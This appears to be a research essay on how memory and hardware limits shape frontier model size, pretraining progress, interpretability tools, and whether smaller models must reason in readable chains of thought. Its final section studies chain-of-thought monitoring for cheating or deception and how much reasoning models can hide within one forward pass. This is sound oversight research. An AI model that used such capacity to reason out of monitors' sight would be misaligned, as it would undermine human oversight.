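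| Year | Power for pretraining | Operations | Sparsity | Active parameters | Total parameters | Serving limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 30 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 30 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
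| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | 30 | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 30 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 2,900 trillion |

The limit for 2028 is based on Kyber, a rack that NVIDIA plans to fill with 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs. The limits for later years assume that NVIDIA will link eight such racks into one scale-up domain for its next generation, Feynman. The 2031 limit is based on the same hardware as the 2030 limit.

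In 2027, a model with 30x sparsity would need 96 trillion total parameters, more than four Rubin racks can serve at the target speed, so the calculation uses 8x. From 2028 onwards, models with 30x sparsity fit, and training compute replaces memory as the limit on size. But this conclusion depends on capping sparsity at 30x. Sarkar and colleagues' formula predicted that more sparsity would keep helping up to about 67x. At 67x, the 2028 model would have the same 7.9 trillion active parameters but about 530 trillion total parameters, and memory would again be the limit.

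The jump in model size between 2026 and 2028 overstates the likely jump in ability. Before rounding, the later model is about 22 times as large. More training compute accounts for a factor of only 2.8, after allowing for the extra text that sparser models need. The shortage of text accounts for a factor of 2.1, and higher sparsity for 3.75. The estimated gain in effective training compute is perhaps 20-fold, because sparsity makes each operation more useful but repeated text makes it less so. From 2028 to 2031, total parameters grow another sixfold, but training operations grow only 11-fold in three years and sparsity doesn't rise. On these assumptions, gains from pretraining would slow after 2028 even as models kept getting much larger.

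### Are the training budgets too high?

The projection's figure for training compute already looks too high for at least one leading company. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. The projection assumes 13 × 10²⁶ operations for 2026 and 2 × 10²⁶ for 2024.

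With 10²⁶ operations and 8x sparsity, the compute-optimal model has about 370 billion active and 3 trillion total parameters. Li's central estimate of 3.5 trillion total parameters for Claude Fable 5 is close to this, but the estimate has a wide margin of error. If the largest training runs remained 13 times smaller than the projected budgets, the same method would give about 35 trillion total parameters for 2028 instead of 240 trillion. Companies could serve such a model on ordinary Rubin racks, without waiting for Kyber.

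McCandlish's figure covers most of the year's released models, so a released model could still exceed it, and it doesn't cover models Anthropic has kept internal. A company that learns to train good models cheaply may also decide to spend more on the next one. The projection is therefore better read as an estimate of what a company could build if it put about 30% of its computing power into a single run than as a forecast of what companies are likely to sell.

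### Changes to NVIDIA's plans

The hardware behind the projection has also become less certain. In July 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) covered a SemiAnalysis report that NVIDIA had postponed Kyber from 2027 because of problems with the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the parts of the rack. SemiAnalysis also said NVIDIA had dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. This would leave NVIDIA with no proven way to link more Rubin Ultra GPUs than its current 72-GPU rack holds.

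In *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, Tu (2026) reports that NVIDIA denied the delay and that sources in Taiwan's supply chain expected little effect on the company's chip roadmap. NVIDIA's reply to a second outlet was vaguer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* quotes it as "Our roadmap is intact" and notes that NVIDIA didn't make clear whether the delay was real.

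In August, the news site The Information reported that NVIDIA was also considering less memory for each Rubin Ultra GPU. Three people with direct knowledge said NVIDIA had tested at least three versions, partly because it might not be able to buy enough advanced memory for the original design, which it had shown with 1 TB of HBM in 16 stacks. Tom's Hardware says the tests included versions with 192 and 256 GB, some with fewer stacks, and with HBM4 instead of the newer HBM4E. A cut to 192 GB is possible but not confirmed.

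The effect of such a cut on model sizes depends on bandwidth, which the reports don't give. An ordinary Rubin GPU has eight stacks of HBM4 and reads 19.2 TB per second. A Rubin Ultra with eight smaller stacks of 24 GB each would have 192 GB and could match that speed. With four stacks of 48 GB, it would have the same capacity but perhaps half the bandwidth. The table is our own calculation, using the method and assumptions of the earlier bound: 37.5 milliseconds per pass, with 4-bit weights in half of the HBM and caches in the other half.

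| Rack | HBM per GPU | Bandwidth per GPU | Time to read all HBM | Racks in pipeline | Limit in whole racks | Limit without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 72 GPUs | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 ms | 4 | 83 trillion | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra, 72 GPUs | 192 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 10 ms | 6 | 83 trillion | 90 trillion |
| Kyber as projected, 144 GPUs | 768 GB | 57.6 TB/s | 13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion | 511 trillion |
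| Kyber, 144 GPUs | 256 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 13 ms | 4 | 147 trillion | 170 trillion |
| Kyber, 144 GPUs | 192 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 10 ms | 6 | 166 trillion | 180 trillion |
| Kyber, 144 GPUs | 192 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 20 ms | 2 | 55 trillion | 76 trillion |

The projection already assumed 768 GB per GPU instead of the 1 TB NVIDIA announced, because memory stacks were expected to be shorter. Cutting this to 192 GB wouldn't lower the limit for 72-GPU racks, but a model of maximum size would need six racks instead of four. Kyber's limit would fall from 442 trillion to between 166 and 180 trillion, mainly because each GPU would read a third as many bytes per second. Each Kyber rack would also have room for only a quarter as much cache, so each read of the weights would serve fewer conversations.

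The projected 2028 model, with 240 trillion parameters, would no longer fit within Kyber's limit, but designers could make it less sparse. If Kyber weren't available, the same training budget at 8x sparsity would give a model with about 9.4 trillion active and 75 trillion total parameters, just within the limit for 72-GPU racks. In the forecast, 30x sparsity is worth about twice as much training compute as 8x, and training compute more than triples between 2027 and 2028. Losing a factor of two would therefore set a company back by about seven months of growth. Under these assumptions, even a long delay to Kyber would be a moderate setback for the best model.

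The delay could last longer than the announcement dates suggest. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of posts on AI hardware, Nesov expected customers to install most of their Rubin Ultra racks only in 2029, even with a launch in 2027. If the launch slips by a year and installation takes as long, customers would install most of the racks in 2030. Google wouldn't have to wait, because its TPU pods are already far larger than Kyber. Nesov thinks the delay would most affect companies like OpenAI that lack very large numbers of TPUs.

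### How many copies can run at once

The supply of HBM also affects how many people can use a model and how fast it runs for them, which forecasts of model size leave out. A company needs only one or a few racks to run its best model and find out what it can do. The projected 2026 model takes up 5 TB at four bits, so it would fit in one GB200 rack with room for caches. The number of such racks that exist determines how many people and software agents can use the model at the same time, and how fast each receives tokens.

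Epoch AI uses total memory bandwidth as a rough measure of the world's capacity to serve models. It estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million TB per second, and that this figure has grown 4.1-fold a year. Epoch multiplied each quarter's shipments from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei by each chip's bandwidth. NVIDIA reports H100s and H200s together, so Epoch estimated when customers switched to the faster H200 from news reports and statements by NVIDIA's chief executive. Assuming different variants of each chip changes the results little, giving totals of 68 to 75 million TB per second and growth of 4.0 to 4.5-fold a year.

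In the earlier example, a GB200 rack with 576 TB per second of memory bandwidth ran 5,760 DeepSeek-R1 conversations of 32,000 tokens, at 85 tokens per second each. The world's total bandwidth equals that of about 120,000 such racks, enough for 700 million of these conversations at once. The true number is much lower, because many of the chips train models and some have worn out or were never installed. Real systems also fall well short of the memory limit, and the leading models are larger than R1. The calculation still shows the scale on which AI could work in parallel. That scale is proportional to bandwidth, and a model that read ten times as many bytes per token would run in a tenth as many copies.

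Further growth in the HBM available for AI has to come mostly from new production. Epoch AI found that AI chips used over 90% of the HBM made in 2025, so AI companies can gain little by outbidding other users. Demand had grown faster than supply, and prices jumped in early 2026.

A memory shortage can reduce the size of each domain without reducing the total number of copies. If NVIDIA puts 192 GB in each GPU instead of 1 TB, the same memory supply is enough for about five times as many GPUs. Together they could hold as many conversations as before, if the models fit in the smaller domains. If HBM production stalled instead, a company could still train a better model on the chips it had, but could only serve it to fewer people or more slowly.

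However, the number of AIs that can run and the ability of the best model aren't fully independent. Reinforcement learning uses the same memory bandwidth as inference, training chips also need HBM, and a company that uses AI agents for its own research benefits from running more of them. Forecasts of the best model's ability should therefore allow for a memory shortage, mainly because it could slow development of the next model. Forecasts of how much work AI does across the economy should account for a shortage's immediate effect.

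### Did larger racks speed up pretraining?

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) presents OpenAI's own record of how well its base models predict text. A base model has gone through pretraining but not reinforcement learning, so the record separates gains in pretraining from those of later stages. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped that developers would adopt the measure as a shared basis for safety standards.

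The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss in earlier sections. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. The ratio between the two rates of decline in loss depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, the evaluation organisation that published the analysis, gives a range of four to ten.

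The timing fits the arrival of 72-GPU racks and the jump in Li's size estimates with GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. OpenAI had therefore reached that loss more than a year before GPT-5.5, but it served GPT-4.5 at a very high price and soon withdrew it from its API. Larger racks may explain why a model with such a low loss became practical to sell.

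Memory limits are a weaker explanation for the rest of the fall. In Mowshowitz's reading, pretraining began to improve with GPT-5.3, which Li estimates has about a trillion parameters or fewer, before the jump in size. GPT-6.2 then went well beyond GPT-5.5. Adding compute at a steady rate should also produce shrinking gains. In Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the Chinchilla formula, ten times as much compute removes about a third of the loss that better training can remove, and the next tenfold increase removes a third of what is left. An acceleration therefore requires a more sudden change. The new racks could be that change, but they also supplied more training compute, so their arrival doesn't show that serving limits had held models back.

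A rival explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after a period of failure. The forum user gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then used its spare compute in several quick steps. Large runs usually take three to four months, which would fit gw's estimate of five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. This account explains both the flat years and the sudden fall without appealing to memory limits.

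Better training data may also have contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and newer designs 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a ten-millionth of the budget McCandlish mentioned, so the relative gains may differ for frontier models. The measurements also end before the break in OpenAI's record. But they show that pretraining can improve a great deal without larger models.

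Some of the acceleration could come from how it was measured. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. That would affect the early part of the record more than the break in 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. The sample is also entirely code, so training on a larger share of code could lower the loss without an equal improvement on other text.

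*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, gives Anthropic's record, which allows a partial comparison with OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change was smaller than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The memory explanation would predict this difference, since Anthropic had 64-chip domains from Amazon while OpenAI depended on NVIDIA. gw's explanation, in which the flat years were OpenAI's own problem, would predict it too. McCandlish's statement suggests that Anthropic made its progress with modest training runs, which makes better data and methods a likelier explanation than scale. Larger domains may still have helped, because a compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be about twice as large as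 H100 servers can serve at the target speed.

Larger racks thus plausibly contributed, especially to the size of GPT-5.5, but they are a poor explanation for the whole acceleration. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training operations on the horizontal axis. If the newer models still stood out, compute alone couldn't explain the acceleration. Parameter counts for the same models would then help separate the effect of size from that of better data and methods.

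### What parameter counts miss

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length before answering. A forecast based on size or pretraining loss would have missed that gain.

The scores of later models don't match the loss record either. According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, nor METR's own index shows an acceleration in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. When models get better at this, scores can rise while loss barely changes, which may have happened in 2024 and 2025. Slower improvement can hide the effect of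 a fall in loss on scores. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a research note that received less review than METR's full reports.

Other evidence ties faster progress to reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure was based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold on the ECI, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and suggests that each may have done so when it adopted large-scale reasoning training. If so, Anthropic's later acceleration needn't mean that either AI itself or larger racks had begun to speed up AI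 development.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress happens outside pretraining. Among open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. On that estimate, about half of recent progress would have continued even if pretraining had stopped improving. Ivanov isn't sure whether the result applies to closed models, or whether it would hold if companies could no longer improve pretraining and put all their effort into the later stages.

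Longer reasoning still depends on memory. A model that reasons ten times as long has the same number of parameters but uses far more of the world's memory bandwidth per question, so bandwidth limits how often people can use the model at its best.

Public models also lag behind what companies have built. Anthropic's published curves include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 describes the November model as a marked improvement over Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. OpenAI's record also ends with an unreleased model. A company can accept slow answers and small batches when testing a model internally, so it could already be using one that is too large for its racks to serve to the public.

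## Are smaller, denser models easier to understand from the inside?

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes as it produces an answer to try to learn why it behaves as it does. This work might become easier if memory limits lead developers to build smaller models. Memory probably limited the size of some models in 2024 and 2025, but the largest open models, such as Kimi K3, are mixtures of experts rather than dense models. Models that are both small and dense are mostly for research or for people's own devices. Google's Gemma 3 family, which has 270 million to 27 billion parameters, serves both purposes.

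### Superposition

A feature is any property of a text that a model represents, such as its language or topic. Models would be much easier to understand if each neuron, one of the intermediate values that a layer computes, represented a single feature. But a model can represent more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, where each feature's direction is a particular combination of neuron values. Researchers call this superposition.

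Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to track three features: French, recipes and computer code. It can space their directions evenly around a circle:

- French: (1, 0)
- Recipe: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Code: (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text has several features, the model adds their directions. To check for one feature, it multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the two products and treats a negative result as zero.

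| Text | Neuron values | French | Recipe | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French novel | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| English recipe | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French recipe | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| French recipe with code | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is present. With two, each signal is half as strong, and with all three the signals cancel out, so superposition suits features that rarely occur together. Superposition also makes single neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron, for example, has the value −0.5 for both an English recipe and an English computer program. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one with a single meaning monosemantic.

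*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) simulated the effect in toy models with 10,240 features. When the features overlapped heavily, loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. A small model has to fit its features into fewer dimensions, which could make it harder to interpret.

### Tools for small models

Researchers often separate overlapping features by training a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of directions and rewrites each set of neuron values as a sum of a few of them. A good list would contain the three directions in the example above. A transcoder is a similar network that imitates the calculation inside a layer.

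*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of tool for every layer of all five Gemma 3 models. It also includes transcoders that follow features across layers, but only for the two smallest models. The size of these transcoders grows with the square of the number of layers, so tripling the layers makes a transcoder about nine times as large.

Even for small models, building these tools takes a lot of compute and storage. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110,000 terabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The five models it covers have about 44 billion parameters in total, so the tools are over 20 times as large, partly because there are many versions of each tool. At the same ratio, tools for Kimi K3 would have more than 60 trillion parameters. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used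 about 15% as much compute as it took to train Gemma 2 9B.

Small models are also easier to run. Gemma 3 27B takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so a university group can load it on a single H100 and record or change any value inside it. Kimi K3 takes up almost 30 times as much. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) studied 12 models in *The Expert Strikes Back* but left out the largest mixtures of experts, such as DeepSeek-V3, because they didn't have enough GPU memory and compute.

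The tools describe a model only approximately. McDougall and colleagues test an autoencoder by replacing a layer's values with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measuring how much the model's loss rises. They acknowledge that autoencoders introduce errors and miss some features, and that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of their quality. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied a related tool to the open Pythia models and found that loss mostly rose by less than 0.2. A rise of 0.2 can still be large. By the formula given earlier, it would make Chinchilla only about as good as a model trained with a hundredth of the compute.

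Some of this expense may be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons can describe a model's computation as compactly as autoencoder features. They used neurons to trace circuits, the groups of connected parts that produce a behaviour. If their result holds for very large models, small models lose part of their cost advantage.

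### Do larger models have clearer neurons?

If superposition occurs because a model has too few neurons to give each feature its own, larger models should have more monosemantic neurons. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found this in very small networks. But *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) sampled 1,000 neurons from each of several pretrained models and found that the average neuron was less monosemantic in larger models.

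Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, suggest how both could be right. At sizes from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, they compared independently trained language models of about the same size and looked for neurons that responded to the same text in each. From the smallest models to the largest, the total number of neurons rose about 50-fold, but the number of shared neurons rose only 7- to 15-fold by their fitted formulas. The shared neurons also became more selective, while the rest still responded to a mix of things.

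Larger models thus have more neurons with a clear meaning, but these make up a smaller share of the total. A researcher looking for one important concept may be more likely to find it in a large model, but accounting for everything a model does should be easier in a small one.

### How much does each parameter store?

The amount of information in a model roughly indicates how much a complete explanation would have to cover. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this amount in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small transformers on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memorisation. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

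Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies and counted only facts that the model could recall. They found that models could store at most about 2 bits per parameter. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), transformers that memorised random labels stored about 0.8 bits per parameter, so the figure depends on the experiment.

| What the model learned | Bits per parameter |
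|---|---|
| Random strings, 32-bit training | 3.83 |
| Random strings, 16-bit training | 3.51 |
| Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| The same, with weights rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| The same, with weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| The same, in a mixture of 32 experts | about 1.5 |
| Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Random labels | 0.8 |

The mixture-of-experts model used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token but stored nearly as much per parameter as a dense model. Using few parameters at a time therefore doesn't mean that it contains much less to explain. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a model with 7 billion parameters can store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

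Overtraining might pack a small model's features more tightly and make them harder to interpret. Morris and colleagues' figure implies that Llama 3 8B can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. It must have reached its limit for memorisation long before training ended.

The strongest evidence for tighter packing is indirect. *Scaling Laws for Precision* suggests that rounding may damage overtrained models more because they have compressed more information into their weights. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that training Pythia models on ten times as much text made this damage about 3.4 times as large. But a model could also become more sensitive to rounding by representing the same features more precisely.

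Other findings suggest that extra training changes what a model stores more than how much it stores. Allen-Zhu and Li think that training beyond 1,000 exposures may add no knowledge. Morris and colleagues found that once a model is full, it retains less about individual texts and learns more general patterns. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, features that had detected particular tokens came to represent broader concepts, even after the model's accuracy had levelled off. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* suggests that longer training would probably have made more of its models' neurons monosemantic. It therefore remains a conjecture that extra training packs features more tightly. A direct test would compare the features of otherwise identical models trained on different amounts of text.

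### Dense models and mixtures of experts

Unlike a dense model, a mixture of experts has a router that sends each token to some of its experts. If each expert handled one subject, researchers could learn a lot just by watching where the tokens go. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found less superposition in toy models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time, which is another reason to hope that these models are easier to understand.

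Herbst and colleagues tested this in real models. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code, from 1 to 64 neurons. One neuron was often nearly enough in mixtures of experts, while the classifiers usually needed several in dense models. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion total parameters and about 1 billion active ones, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which takes up about the same memory. The models that used the smallest share of their experts had the clearest neurons.

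However, the comparison favours mixtures of experts in two ways. The researchers searched every expert in every layer for the best result, which gave these models many more chances to succeed. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

It is less clear whether a whole expert has a single purpose. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe each expert from the passages where it contributed most. They then checked whether another model could use the description to recognise new passages. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another dealt with Iranian provinces and districts.

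In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a different conclusion. For each expert, they found the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and they sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert handled only one subject, its 20 features would all fall in the same group, while 20 features chosen at random would fall in about 17 groups. For the experts in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the average was 11 groups. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated subjects can share an expert without much interference because they seldom appear together.

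Both teams studied OLMoE-1B-7B, but Lasy and colleagues' descriptions of its experts scored only 0.60. The results are compatible, because Herbst and colleagues described experts at their most active, while Lasy and colleagues tried to predict when the router would choose them. An expert may have one conspicuous function and many minor ones that a description of the first would miss.

Routing can also be misleading. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) show in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that a router sends tokens to similar experts whenever the model represents those tokens similarly. Researchers must therefore understand those representations before they can understand the routing, and that is already the hard part with dense models. Wang and colleagues also found that the experts a model uses while reading a prompt don't predict which ones it will use while answering.

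Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that neurons specialise more clearly than experts. In six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each subject, such as medicine or mathematics. The neurons selected from two samples of text on the same subject overlapped by 58 to 74%, compared with 15 to 24% for different subjects. The specialised neurons were spread over experts that also handled other subjects.

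Even a model designed to be easy to interpret may have few single-purpose experts. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) made each expert as simple as possible and found that 15% of them specialised in one recognisable concept.

There is therefore better evidence that individual neurons in mixture-of-experts models are interpretable than that whole experts are. But the largest of these models have a very large number of neurons. Kimi K3 has 82,432 routed experts with 3,072 neurons each, or about 253 million neurons, while the largest dense language models that Dravid and colleagues studied have about 2 million.

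### Models with few connections

Even in a sparse mixture of experts, nearly all the weights are nonzero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. In the most extreme ones, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

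The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it could still do the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss.

One circuit determines whether a piece of quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark and another records its type. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies the type to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

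Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and confirmed that this made the model give the wrong answer. The same trick, which they found by studying the readable model, also worked on dense models of similar ability.

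In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined weight-sparse models one weight at a time. They deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. They counted the weight as explained only if the rule also worked on new text. By their strictest measure, they explained 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two weight-sparse models, but only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

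Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models, though easier to read, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models to reach the frontier. They hope instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3. They also propose training a weight-sparse model to mirror a frontier model on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those that involve deception. In early tests with small models, they changed a feature in a weight-sparse model and made the corresponding change in a dense model, whose predictions then shifted as expected.

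### From a small model to a large one

Researchers can study small models far more thoroughly than frontier models, but this helps them understand frontier models only if the findings carry over. Some findings have carried over, at least among models of moderate size. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested whether automatic descriptions of features still hold when the language, script or wording of a text changes. Its main results for Gemma 3 27B also held for the 1B and 12B versions, and the overall pattern held for Llama 3.1 8B.

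Dravid and colleagues found neurons shared between separately trained models, which suggests that such models often learn some of the same features. But they compared models of similar size, so their results don't show how many of a small model's neurons have a counterpart in a much larger one. As scale increased, more of the shared neurons specialised in subjects such as code and mathematics.

Some mechanisms may be missing from small models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoders to look for internal planning in Qwen3 models and found that it develops with model size. A researcher who studied only the smallest models could wrongly conclude that language models don't plan ahead. Gao and colleagues warn that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. Finding a mechanism in a small model is a good reason to look for it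 in larger ones, but failing to find it there is weak evidence that larger models lack it.

Findings should carry over more reliably between versions of the same model. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at different points in training. The rankings hardly changed during post-training, when a model learns to follow instructions (correlations above 0.99), but changed more during pretraining (0.84 to 0.94). McDougall and colleagues could therefore adapt autoencoders from Gemma's base models to the instruction-tuned versions instead of training new ones.

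A distilled model can inherit its teacher's traits, but it is trained to match the teacher's outputs and may do so through different internal mechanisms. In the unlearning experiments described earlier, two models gave nearly the same outputs although one had a hidden ability that the other lacked. An explanation of a distilled model's behaviour is therefore only a hypothesis about its teacher until someone tests it on the teacher. Outsiders usually can't do that with the leading closed models because they don't have access to the weights.

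## Do memory limits make models reason in readable text?

Overseers who can't explain a model's internal values can still read what it writes. Most leading models produce a chain of thought, a written series of reasoning steps, before they answer. A person, or a second model acting as a monitor, can check this text for signs of cheating or deception. If memory limits made models write down more of their reasoning, they would also make AI easier to oversee. The argument for this has four premises:

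1. Memory limits keep models smaller than they would otherwise be.
2. A smaller model can do less reasoning in one forward pass, which is a single run through its layers.
3. On hard problems, it must therefore write out steps that a larger model could do without writing.
4. The written steps reflect the reasoning that produces the answer.

The first premise was probably true of some models in 2024 and 2025. The other three are harder to establish.

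### How much reasoning fits in one forward pass?

A transformer does a lot of work in parallel, but each layer has to wait for the one before it, and the model can carry a result from the last layer back to the first only by writing a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the longest chain of simple operations that a model can perform between one readable point and the next. For example, a neuron with four inputs multiplies each by a weight (one step), adds the results in pairs (two steps) and applies a simple function (one step), for a depth of 4.

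They calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length:

| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

Larger models have more room for hidden reasoning, as the second premise requires. But 27 times as many parameters give only 2.6 times the depth, because depth depends mainly on the number of layers.

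Memory limits total parameters, but developers can add parameters as experts without adding layers, which weakens the link between memory and depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automated method gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion total and 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. The mixture of experts had only 28 layers, which probably explains much of the difference. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but 93 layers instead of 126. A company short of memory might even choose a denser model with more layers, which would have more room for hidden reasoning.

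### What models can solve without writing

Depth limits how much a model can reason without writing, but models may use little of that capacity. Researchers measure how much they use by having them answer without written reasoning. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, rated mathematics problems by how long they take a person. Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that take a person 3.5 minutes. This time had doubled every nine months across successive models, and at that pace it would reach about 9 minutes a year later.

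Successive models also differ in their training, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of size. Depth isn't the only constraint, either. ryan_greenblatt had found earlier that repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improves the answers, though repetition adds almost nothing to the model's serial depth and mainly gives it more tokens to process in parallel.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) compared models of different sizes within the same families, up to 14 billion parameters. In the test, four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model must work out their order after 2 to 24 swaps. Without written steps, accuracy on two swaps rose from 9% for the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% for the largest. On four or more swaps, even the models that could do the task with written steps averaged 4.1% without them, no better than the 4.2% expected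 from guessing. With written steps, the largest Qwen3 model solved nearly every problem with 24 swaps.

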